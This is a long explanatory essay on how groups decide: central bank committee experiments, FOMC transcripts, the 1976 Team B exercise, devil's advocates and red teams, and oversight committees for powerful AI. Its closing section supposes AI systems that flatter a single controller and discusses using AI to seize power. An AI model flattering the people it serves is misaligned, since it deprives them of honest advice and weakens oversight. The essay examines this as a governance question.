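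But a rate-setting committee works in much safer conditions than a junta. The law sets the committee's goals and limits its powers. A member who loses a vote is in no danger and votes again at the next meeting. If raising the rate by a quarter of a percentage point proves to be a mistake, the committee can reverse it within weeks. Central banks are therefore better evidence of how experts decide together in safe conditions than of how frightened rulers decide.

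### Colored balls and a model economy

Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve with the impression that committees are slow. He and the economist John Morgan tested this on Princeton students in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2000; journal version 2005). Cooper and Kagel's paper has the same main title.

In the first of two experiments, students watched a computer draw balls from an electronic urn that held equal numbers of blue and red. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 percent one color. Students had to say which color had become more common, and could watch up to 40 draws before answering. They started each round with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct answer, and lost one for each draw by which they answered too early or too late. If the mix changed on the eighth draw and a student answered correctly after the fifteenth, she scored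 93. A central banker has a similar problem when she has to judge from a few bad figures whether the economy has turned.

The same people played alone and in groups of five. They averaged 83.7 points alone and 86.8 together, a gain of 3.7 percent. Blinder and Morgan calculated that the best possible strategy could not average more than 89.25, so the gain is larger than it looks. Groups chose the wrong color 10.7 percent of the time and individuals 15.7 percent. Groups waited for about the same number of draws as individuals, though they probably took more time.

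In the second experiment, students set the interest rate in a model economy for 20 quarters. The economy started with unemployment at 5 percent, inflation at 2 percent and the interest rate at 7 percent. Students tried to keep unemployment and inflation at those levels, and lost a point for every tenth of a percentage point that either one was off. They also lost 10 points each time they changed the interest rate, to discourage fiddling. Sometime in the first ten quarters, demand permanently rose or fell, but small random shocks made this hard to notice.

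Suppose demand rises. Ignoring the random shocks, unemployment falls immediately to 4.7 percent. If the interest rate stays at 7 percent, unemployment falls to about 4.5 percent the next quarter and 4.4 percent the quarter after, while inflation rises to 2.15 and then 2.3 percent. A student could easily mistake these movements for noise. But as inflation rises, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, which raises demand further. The student needs to raise the rate to at least 8 percent, and the longer she waits, the more inflation she has to undo.

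Individuals averaged 85.3 points and groups 88.3, a gain of 3.5 percent, almost the same as in the urn experiment. Groups made their first change in the right direction 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for individuals, and again they were no slower. Their scores also varied about half as much, which supports Blinder's idea of committees as insurance. The more changeable groups at the Hebrew University had voted without talking, but a later experiment in London suggests that the lack of discussion may not explain the difference.

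Every group played some rounds under majority rule and others under unanimity, and Blinder and Morgan found almost no difference in decision quality. Once three or four students agreed, the others usually gave in immediately. None of the members' average, median or best scores predicted the group's score well, which seems to count against "truth wins". But in the urn experiment, students' individual scores differed little more than chance would explain, so a group had no reliably better player to follow.

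### The London committees

Economists at the Bank of England ran a similar experiment with 170 students at the London School of Economics (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot 2005, *Committees Versus Individuals*). The students played alone, then in committees of five, then alone again. Each committee member entered a preferred interest rate on a separate computer, and the program used the median. Scoring was harsher than at Princeton, with players losing 40 points if they missed both targets by half a percentage point.

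Individual students averaged 41 points and committees 68. A simple rule for setting rates, which the researchers derived with full knowledge of the model, averaged 85. Committees closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between individuals and the rule. They also did better than all but their best member, even when the researchers judged members only by their final rounds, after plenty of practice.

Committees can outvote members who perform very badly, but this explains only part of the improvement. In the final individual rounds, the average student scored 51 and the median member of each committee scored about 55, 13 points below the committees. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to members pooling their judgment and learning from one another's votes.

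They may overestimate the effect of learning. Even a good player makes some bad choices, and taking the median vote each quarter can cancel these out. Comparing a committee with its third-best player doesn't capture this benefit, because that player's score still includes such mistakes.

Half the committee rounds allowed discussion and half did not. Committees scored 67 with discussion and 69 without, a difference that was not significant. So most of these committees' gain came from seeing and combining votes. Earlier trials with the Bank's own staff gave a different result, perhaps because professionals have more to teach one another. The students also all saw the same figures, whereas members of a real committee may know different things.

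Committees were also steadier. Within a round, 92 percent of individuals moved interest rates more than the rule did, but only 9 percent of committees did. This is a clear shift toward caution, and it probably helped, because large movements made the economy harder to control. Some of the shift is arithmetic, though, since the median of five erratic votes is usually less erratic than any one of them.

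### Appointing a leader

Every real rate-setting committee has a chair. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) tested whether having one helps by rerunning their model economy with 252 Berkeley students in groups of four or eight. In half the groups, the student who had scored highest when playing alone became the leader. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double for the group's score.

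Groups again did better than individuals, scoring 86.6 points to 81.1. Having a leader made no difference to a group's score once the researchers allowed for the members' ability, even though leaders had scored 10.8 points more than their teammates on average when playing alone. The average ability of the whole group predicted its score better than the leader's ability did. Groups of eight did slightly better than groups of four, mainly because they changed the interest rate less often.

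The leaders in this experiment had very little power. Ties were rare, so the casting vote seldom mattered, and a leader could not choose the members or damage anyone's career. Everyone also had the same goal, because the scoring rule fixed the weights on unemployment and inflation. Blinder and Morgan add that their leaders faced no crises, and that 90 minutes is too short to earn a group's respect. The result suggests that making the cleverest person chair adds little on a technical problem, but the experiment did not test leaders whom the others fear.

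### When a committee replaces a governor

Israel provides the clearest comparison from a real central bank. From 1954, the governor of the Bank of Israel set interest rates alone. He had an advisory committee, but he appointed its members and could ignore them. A 2010 law gave the decision to a committee of six, including three outsiders chosen by the government. The committee first set the rate in October 2011. Stanley Fischer was governor before the change and for almost two years after it, so a change of governor can't explain any difference in rate decisions during that period.

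Ruge-Murcia and Riboni (2016), in *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking*, examined 257 decisions from 1995 to 2015. The committee changed the interest rate less often than the governors had, and by smaller amounts. In June 2002 an earlier governor, David Klein, raised it by 1.5 percentage points in a single unscheduled decision. The researchers also estimated what a committee would have done under the inflation and unemployment the governors faced, and what a governor would have done under the conditions the committee faced. They concluded that economic conditions could not fully explain the difference.

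The comparison is still imperfect. Israel's interest rate had fallen to 0.1 percent by March 2015, which left anyone in charge little room to cut. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni also leave open whether the committee's slower pace made Israelis better off. But the committee seems to have been more than a formality. At least one member dissented in 16 of its first 51 meetings, and Fischer once had to use his casting vote.

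New Zealand made a similar change in April 2019 and also kept its governor, Adrian Orr. The new committee made large changes to the interest rate, cutting it by half a percentage point that August and by three-quarters of a point at an emergency meeting in March 2020, then raising it from 0.25 to 5.5 percent between 2021 and 2023. Orr might have moved just as far alone, or further. The pandemic began so soon after the reform that a before-and-after comparison reveals little about the committee's effect.

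In 1997, Britain moved monetary policy decisions from the chancellor of the exchequer to a committee. Any improvement could have come from replacing a politician with specialists rather than from replacing one person with several. Canadian law still gives the power to the governor, and Blanchflower and Levin treat Canada as the only advanced economy without a monetary policy committee. In practice, the governor decides with a governing council. Ruge-Murcia (2022) found that the bank's decisions look like compromises between the governor and the council's median member, so even a governor with sole legal power may not decide alone.

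None of these comparisons shows whether committees keep inflation closer to target than single governors do. The evidence that committees make better decisions comes mainly from studies of students, while studies of real central banks mostly measure how quickly they act.

### Why real committees move slowly

Committees may move slowly because they want more than a bare majority before they change anything. In *Monetary Policy by Committee*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010) compared four models of how committees decide: the median member's preference prevails, the chair decides alone, the others accept or reject the chair's proposal, or any change needs a large majority. They tested the models on decisions by five central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. The large-majority model fitted best at all five, although their formal rules differ.

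Suppose a five-member committee starts with an interest rate of 3.25 percent. The table shows the rate it sets at three meetings under two rules. If a change needs four votes, the committee moves the rate a quarter of a percentage point at a time until fewer than four members want to go further.

| Meeting | Rates the five members prefer (percent) | Result by simple majority | Result if four must agree |
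|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.25, 3.50, 3.75, 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 3.50, 3.75, 4.00, 4.25, 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.25, 3.50, 3.75, 4.00, 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

With a simple majority, the committee changes the rate three times. If four members must agree, it changes the rate once. Under the four-vote rule, the committee reacts late to the need for higher rates but avoids an increase that it would soon have to reverse. Whether this is prudent depends on what happens next, because the four-vote rule makes the existing rate harder to change even when keeping it is the more dangerous choice.

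This seems to contradict Blinder and Morgan's finding that groups needing unanimity were no slower. But the students in their experiment shared one goal and had no reputation or long-held theory to defend, so the minority gave in easily. Disagreements between real committee members persist. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), many differences between supposed hawks and doves at the Federal Reserve are about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. Members are unlikely to settle that question with a few more minutes of discussion.

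### How much power does the chair have?

Members of the Bank of England's committee vote individually, and the governor sometimes loses. The Federal Reserve's committee, the FOMC, has traditionally been closer to the "autocratically collegial" type. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni cite figures showing that at least one member dissented in 64 percent of the Bank of England's meetings and 34 percent of the Federal Reserve's. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, compared these two banks and the European Central Bank over more than 20 years and found that all three built consensus in much the same way.

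The chair's proposal always passes at the FOMC. *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2020) suggests that this is because chairs propose only what they expect to pass. In the paper's model, the chair makes the first proposal, but if the committee rejects it, the median member may get a chance to make her own. The more likely she is to get that chance, the closer the chair's first proposal has to be to what she wants. The model fitted decisions from 1974 to 2008 better than a model in which the chair acts as a dictator, and this held under every chair, including Greenspan.

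This is compatible with Greenspan's victory in February 1994, when most members wanted twice the increase he did. A member in the middle would have preferred his small increase to no change, and defeating the chair would have embarrassed the whole committee. He got the policy he wanted, but probably only because it was fairly close to what most members wanted.

The economists Christina and David Romer read the transcripts and concluded that the chair was more powerful, with beliefs that were almost always central to the decision. Statistical models may miss some of this influence. If the chair persuades the median member before the vote, or that member adjusts her opinion to match his, the result looks like a compromise even though the chair got everything he wanted.

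### When the members learned about the transcripts

The Federal Reserve had recorded FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that the staff had typed up the recordings first and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones with a five-year delay.

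Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read them. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to test whether members who care about their careers object less when the public will read what they say. They found that members became less willing to disagree with the chair.

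Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and harms from publishing the transcripts. They used a computer program to sort the members' words into topics. After 1993, members interrupted one another less, read more from prepared remarks and used more numbers. The economy was also changing, which may have affected how members talked, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members should care more about the transcripts because their reputations are less settled.

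FOMC meetings begin with a discussion of the economy, for which members can prepare. In this part, newer members used more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. Later the committee discusses what to do, and members have to respond to one another. Here the newer members spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less language of disagreement. The prospect of publication therefore seems to have made them prepare more and conform more during debate. The accountability experiments showed the same two tendencies under different conditions.

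To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured whether colleagues later took up the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, especially with Greenspan, which suggests that their preparation was useful. But a member could raise a topic that Greenspan later discussed without changing his mind about the interest rate. The transcripts also omit private conversations, so they would overstate conformity if members started settling their disagreements by telephone before the meeting.

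### Dissent and the charge of groupthink

Critics of the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve often point to unanimous votes as a sign of groupthink. In the summer of 2024, the Bank of England cut its rate by five votes to four, within 24 hours of a unanimous Federal Reserve decision. *Beware of the Fed's contrived consensus* (Manila Times, 2024) treats the close vote as the more honest response to a hard question.

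Yet members can dissent openly without persuading their colleagues. In August 2008, when the United States had been in recession for eight months, David Blanchflower voted to cut British interest rates, one colleague voted to raise them, and the other seven voted for no change. Blanchflower later became a leading critic of groupthink at central banks. He was right about the recession, but his colleagues had heard his argument and rejected it. They may have been closed-minded, or more worried about inflation, which was then well above target.

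The Bank of England's committee has remained openly divided. In August 2025 it needed a second round of voting for the first time in its history. Four members wanted to keep the rate at 4.25 percent, four wanted to cut it by a quarter of a point, and Alan Taylor wanted to cut it by half a point. Taylor then settled for the smaller cut, which passed five to four. Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor who had helped run the London experiment two decades earlier, voted to keep the rate unchanged. That experiment's median rule would have produced the same quarter-point cut without a second vote.

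Dissent has also become more common at the Federal Reserve. In July 2025 two governors voted against the chair, Jerome Powell, the first time since 1993 that two governors had dissented at the same meeting. In December three members opposed the committee's quarter-point rate cut. Stephen Miran wanted a larger cut, and Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none.

Political pressure makes it hard to interpret these votes as a simple recovery from groupthink. President Trump was publicly demanding lower rates and looking for Powell's successor, and Miran was on leave from a job as a White House adviser. The members who wanted lower rates gave economic reasons, and probably believed them. But a member who hopes to please a president may dissent from the committee in order to conform to the president's wishes.

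In January 2026 Trump chose Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, to replace Powell. Warsh had reviewed the Bank of England's procedures in 2014 and recommended that it publish, after eight years, transcripts of the meeting where members vote, but leave their earlier discussions unrecorded so that they could think aloud and change their minds. The Bank adopted the idea. Ellen Meade, who had studied the FOMC transcripts with Stasavage, told the journalist Kathleen Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that she expected Warsh to seek more open debate at the Federal Reserve as well.

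## The 1976 Team B exercise, devil's advocates and multiple advocacy

A government that wants more open debate can appoint people to disagree. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts read its secret files on Soviet nuclear weapons and argue against its own analysts, in an experiment now known as Team B.

Every year the American intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of executives, scientists and retired officials, thought these estimates understated both the Soviet buildup and the ambitions behind it. According to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter on August 8, 1975, proposing a "competitive analysis" of the same evidence. CIA director William Colby resisted,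 but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. In May 1976 Bush wrote "let her fly!! OK." on an aide's note asking permission to send out draft ground rules.

### How Richard Pipes's panel was chosen

The exercise had three B teams. Two studied technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet air defenses. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied what the Soviet Union wanted its weapons for.

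Team B's leader was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who had criticized détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. In *Team B* (1986), Pipes recalls asking CIA officials whether his panel should judge between opposing views or argue for one. They told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make the strongest case he could. He took two members from a list the CIA gave him and proposed nine more, and the CIA accepted seven of them. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and General Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

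The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B's final report, states that the organizers deliberately picked analysts with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official one. Their task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested, and nobody asked whether a good case could be made that they were less threatening.

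Team B mainly accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Most American strategists believed that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nuclear weapons were therefore useful only for deterring an attack. Team B argued that the CIA had wrongly attributed this belief to Soviet leaders, whose military writings and civil defense program suggested that they were preparing to fight and win. It also accused the CIA's analysts of relying too much on satellite photographs and too little on what Soviet officers wrote.

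The members had twelve weeks or less to read the evidence and write their report. They admitted that this was too little time and that the report had flaws as a result.

### The confrontation and the leaks

The two sides worked separately at first. The CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977) records that they then met to criticize each other's drafts, revised them, and presented their views to the heads of the intelligence agencies before those officials considered the year's estimate.

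The fullest outside account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee found that the technical panels and the government's analysts had learned from each other. The two sides exchanged ideas much less over Soviet objectives. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and the committee concluded that the choice of Team B's members had settled the outcome in advance.

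Someone also leaked the exercise to the press while it was going on, and the committee could not establish who. Newspapers printed garbled accounts shortly before Jimmy Carter, who wanted a new arms treaty and a smaller defense budget, became president. The committee said one newspaper was wrong to claim that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate.

Team B's effect on the estimate is still disputed. Pipes claimed that CIA analysts gave up mirror-imaging and that his panel emboldened officials who already shared its views. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, thought the effect was small. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, he accepts that Team B encouraged the more hawkish military intelligence services and made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious. But he attributes any later shift toward Team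 B's forecasts of particular weapons to new evidence.

The 1976 estimate contains no single answer to Team B's question. All the military services dissented, saying that the Soviet Union was working toward a dominant position in the world. The State Department dissented because it doubted that Soviet leaders expected to gain any advantage that would change their behavior much. The Air Force had made similar complaints for years, so the dissents don't show that Team B persuaded anyone.

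### Checking Team B's claims

Garthoff compared Team B's claims with what the government learned later and concluded that nearly all the team's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He had worked on the arms negotiations that several Team B members distrusted, so he was not neutral, but many of the errors can be confirmed by counting.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What the government later found |
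|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, possibly for use against the United States | 235, deployed for missions in Europe and Asia |
| Mobile missiles | Soviet forces could convert the medium-range SS-20 to reach America | They converted none |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was unlikely to restrain strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and kept it slow for nine years |
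| Detecting submarines | Some new kinds of detector might already be in service | The threat never appeared |

When Team B made its bomber forecast, it knew of only about 20 Backfires, at two bases. It also acknowledged evidence that the plane was meant for shorter missions, such as the small number of tankers available to refuel it in flight. But it wrongly treated what the bomber could do with enough refueling as a good guide to how Soviet commanders planned to use it.

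The submarine argument is more interesting because it contains a mistake of logic. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to destroy, since nobody could find them in the open ocean. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, for example by their magnetism or their wakes. Yet American intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed some already.

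Failing to find something can't make it more likely to exist, unless finding nothing is itself a sign of concealment. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the Soviets had deployed a detector, and a 50 percent chance that American intelligence would have noticed if they had. Finding no detector should have lowered the chance that one was deployed from 20 percent to about 11 percent. The large research program was a fair reason for concern, but the failure to find a detector should have reduced that concern slightly.

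Team B hedged this argument. It wrote that nobody could forecast with any assurance whether the Soviet research would succeed, only that the chance was not zero, and it asked for a review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality". Later critics have sometimes misdescribed the argument. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* says the claim was about a "stealthy" Soviet submarine, but it was about finding American submarines.

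### The case for Team B

The advisory board had good reason to distrust the estimates. In 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missiles in mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Their forecasts stayed too low for several years, as Garthoff also reports. The agencies had assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, which looks very much like the mirror-imaging that Team B complained about.

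Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that if the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been too low, it made sense to ask people who had always thought they were too low. He said that in 1962, after the agencies had greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, he would have picked people who thought the estimates were too high. His colleague Malcolm Wallop objected that the Senate committee had judged the exercise without asking who was right about the Soviet Union. Pipes made the same complaint about the newspapers.

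Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging and argues that the habit still harms American assessments of other countries.

Garthoff's comparison largely answers Wallop's point. Team B was probably right about how the analysts had gone wrong in the 1960s, but the agencies had stopped making that error by the time it met. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces, so Team B was pushing the agencies further into overestimation.

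### Replacing one bias with another

A one-sided challenge can help when the official estimate is wrong in the direction the challengers suspect. Suppose the true danger from a rival is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the official estimate is 3. A challenge team of alarmed experts says 9. A president who splits the difference arrives at 6, closer to the truth than the official figure. But if the official estimate is already 5, splitting the difference gives him 7, so the challenge makes his estimate worse. If he also hears from a team picked from the other side, which says 1, the three figures average 4.3 in the first case and 5 in the second.

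So Moynihan's argument works only if somebody already knows which way the estimate is wrong. If nobody knows, it is safer to follow the Senate committee's recommendation that outside panels be broadly representative and closely monitored.

Discussion tends to make like-minded people more extreme, and it may have done so to Team B's members too. Nobody recorded their private opinions before the first meeting, so this can't be checked, and the choice of members alone might explain the report. Either way, the members had little reason to test their assumptions on each other. One skeptic on the panel might have caught the weakness in the submarine argument.

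### George's multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George had proposed a different way to organize disagreement in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He argued that a president should hear rival options from officials who really favored them, while someone else kept the debate fair.

George set three main conditions. The advocates need roughly comparable resources, including information, staff, expertise, influence and skill in argument. The president or someone close to him must help supervise the process. Each side must have enough time to answer the other.

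The custodian, George's name for the person who keeps the debate fair, strengthens advocates who are too weak to be heard, brings in outsiders if nobody inside will argue for an unpopular option, and arranges independent checks on assumptions that everyone shares. George thought a custodian could not do this well while also promoting a policy of his own. McGeorge Bundy, for example, passed rival papers to Johnson in 1965 but had been urging Johnson to use force.

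Team B met almost none of these conditions. Junior analysts faced a former deputy secretary of defense, and the outsiders had twelve weeks. Bush supervised the exercise, but as head of the CIA he was responsible for one of the two competitors. The exercise also had no advocate for the view that the official estimate was too alarming.

I. M. Destler replied to George in the same issue of the journal, emphasizing the limits and drawbacks of multiple advocacy. Some of these are easy to see. A president who dislikes open argument will find ways around it. Advocates who expect to lose may leak to the press, or bargain privately and present the president with a compromise as if it were unanimous. A staff member who remains neutral on every question may lose influence to one who gives the president the advice he wants. A debate among existing departments won't expose a mistake they all make.

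The evidence for multiple advocacy comes mostly from case studies. Roger Porter's *Presidential Decision Making* (1980) describes Ford's Economic Policy Board, where an aide without a strong agenda made sure that the departments' competing proposals reached the president. Porter thought it worked well, but he had helped run it. Burke and Greenstein's comparison of Eisenhower with Johnson also favors an orderly debate, though the two presidents faced very different situations. These studies show that multiple advocacy can bring more options and objections to a leader, but they can't establish that the leader would have decided worse without it.

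### Devil's advocates in experiments

It is much easier to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favored option whatever he or she believes. The name comes from the Catholic official who used to argue against making someone a saint.

Charles Schwenk combined the results of the experiments on this method in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990). The experiments compared three ways of advising a decision maker. In the first, an expert recommends a plan and nobody challenges it. In the second, a devil's advocate criticizes the plan. In the third, called dialectical inquiry, someone presents a complete counterplan based on opposite assumptions. The researchers measured results such as how accurately people made predictions and how well they solved business problems.

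Devil's advocacy did better than unchallenged expert advice. Dialectical inquiry showed no clear advantage over it. This is evidence of better decisions, but only modest support for appointing a critic in a cabinet. In many of the experiments, people working alone read a critique from someone they would never meet, whereas cabinet members would have to listen to a colleague whose job depended on the leader.

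*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) reports an experiment with a similar result. Groups using either form of structured conflict made better recommendations about a business case than groups seeking consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily, and were more eager to keep working together. A leader may therefore be tempted to drop structured conflict even when it works.

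### Assigned and authentic dissent

People may not take a critic seriously if they know she was assigned to criticize. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared a dissenter who believed what she was saying with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version the rest of the group did not know what the advocate thought, in another they knew she disagreed with her assigned position, and in the third they knew she agreed with it.

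The authentic dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three assigned devil's advocates. Even an advocate who believed her own arguments was less effective when the group knew she had been assigned to make them. This suggests that Johnson weakened Ball's case by calling him a devil's advocate, whether or not he meant to.

In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for their original view. This is a serious drawback for a leader who appoints a critic so that he can feel he has considered everything.

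Both experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether they reached the correct decision. The best evidence on correct decisions comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006). They gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about four job candidates. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even if every member was initially wrong. These groups discussed the information more intensively and repeated shared facts somewhat less.

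Authentic dissent has better evidence behind it than devil's advocacy, at least when the information needed to find the correct answer is spread among the members. But sincere dissenters can still be wrong. Team B's members believed what they argued, but they shared the same objections to the CIA's view, so the panel had little of the internal disagreement that helped Schulz-Hardt's groups.

### Israel's review unit

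Israel's military intelligence service has had a permanent devil's advocate for decades. Egypt and Syria's attack in October 1973 surprised Israel because its analysts were convinced that Egypt would not yet go to war. Afterward the service created a small unit, often known by an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "on the contrary", to challenge its assessments.

The unit had several features that experts recommend for red teams, which are groups that attack an organization's own plans or beliefs to find their weaknesses. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's officers were experienced and respected. They wrote papers opposing the official view and could send them directly to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision makers.

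None of this prevented the surprise of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Senior officers had believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a war. Israeli journalists later reported that the review unit had questioned this belief in the weeks before the attack, with little effect.

Authentic dissent also failed before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times in late 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

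Part of the problem may come from the job itself. If the official assessment is right 95 percent of the time, a unit that always opposes it will be wrong in 19 papers out of 20, and busy commanders will learn to expect this. The unit could oppose only weak assessments, but it would have to know in advance which ones were weak. Commanders might have responded to the unit's doubts more usefully by taking a few small precautions, such as keeping more soldiers on the border during a holiday, than by deciding whether it was right.

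The failure shows that a skilled critic with direct access to the leadership may change nothing. The unit may still have been useful, since nobody outside the service knows how many smaller mistakes it corrected.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry and red teams

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended red teams for a similar reason. In its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), it found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's main plan dated from 2011 and was for influenza. The inquiry found that ministers had not heard a wide enough range of scientific opinion or challenged the advice they received. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and that groupthink had weakened their advice.

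Some of this may not have been groupthink in Janis's sense, since experts who have studied influenza for years can sincerely agree that it is the greatest danger. Protecting dissenters would help if advisers were hiding their doubts, but if they had none, someone needed to bring in people who knew more about other diseases.

The inquiry recommended that all four UK governments use red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge their emergency planning. Outsiders have less reason to fear for their careers and may know of dangers that officials have missed. But someone has to choose them, and a minister who thinks his scientists are too cautious could appoint people who agree with him, as the advisory board's supporters did in 1976, and call the result independent scrutiny.

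There is little direct evidence that red teams of this kind improve a government's decisions. They can produce more criticism, but pandemics are too rare for anyone to compare countries that use red teams with countries that don't. Organizers could run a smaller test by writing an emergency plan with a dozen known flaws, giving it to several red teams chosen in different ways, and counting the flaws each team finds and the sound parts it wrongly condemns.

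## Committees that direct powerful AI

AI companies have begun to appoint outside reviewers and independent committees. A few directors, executives and officials decide whether to train a more capable model, or whether to release one that could help people attack computer networks. Researchers know very little about how these people deliberate, so forecasts of their behavior are based mostly on studies of other groups.

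### What the existing bodies can stop

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

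Some companies already had bodies with more definite powers. The table compares two of these with the ones in the accord.

| Body | What it can decide or stop | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee under the accord | Oversees the controls and ensures that the company fixes problems | The quoted terms don't mention stopping training or a release |
| Outside auditor under the accord | Assesses whether the controls work as intended | The quoted terms don't mention ordering changes |
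| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release, under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 | Needs accurate information from the staff it oversees |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority | A large enough majority of stockholders can change its rules without its consent |

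A director could argue that ensuring a problem is fixed includes holding back the model until it is, but a chief executive could disagree. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. So each company can presumably choose its own auditor, much as a junta would choose its own reviewer.

Formal powers can also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

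A centralized national project would put the decisions under a government. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. The recommendation covered funding and contracts, but not who would decide how to use the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless they must to reduce other risks. If they do centralize it, the report recommends designing the project so that nobody can use it to seize power.

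### Several controllers or one

If one person controlled the most powerful AI, he could surround himself with people who depend on him and AI systems that flatter him. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that colleagues with power of their own could challenge his opinions and improve his values over time. It estimates that most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of controllers from one to somewhere between 10 and 100. The benefit also depends on the controllers spending time with one another, since each could instead withdraw into his own circle of admirers.

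Several controllers may also have more varied values than one would. In one of Forethought's models, most powerful people would be content with a good life for humanity close to home and would care little about distant galaxies. One member of the group who was strongly committed to doing good could then obtain those distant resources while giving up little in return, and use them well.

Forethought guesses that somewhere between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million people would do this and have the right values. If the share is 1 in 4, a committee of seven randomly chosen people has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If it is 1 in a million, the chance is about 1 in 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether a committee of seven would benefit.

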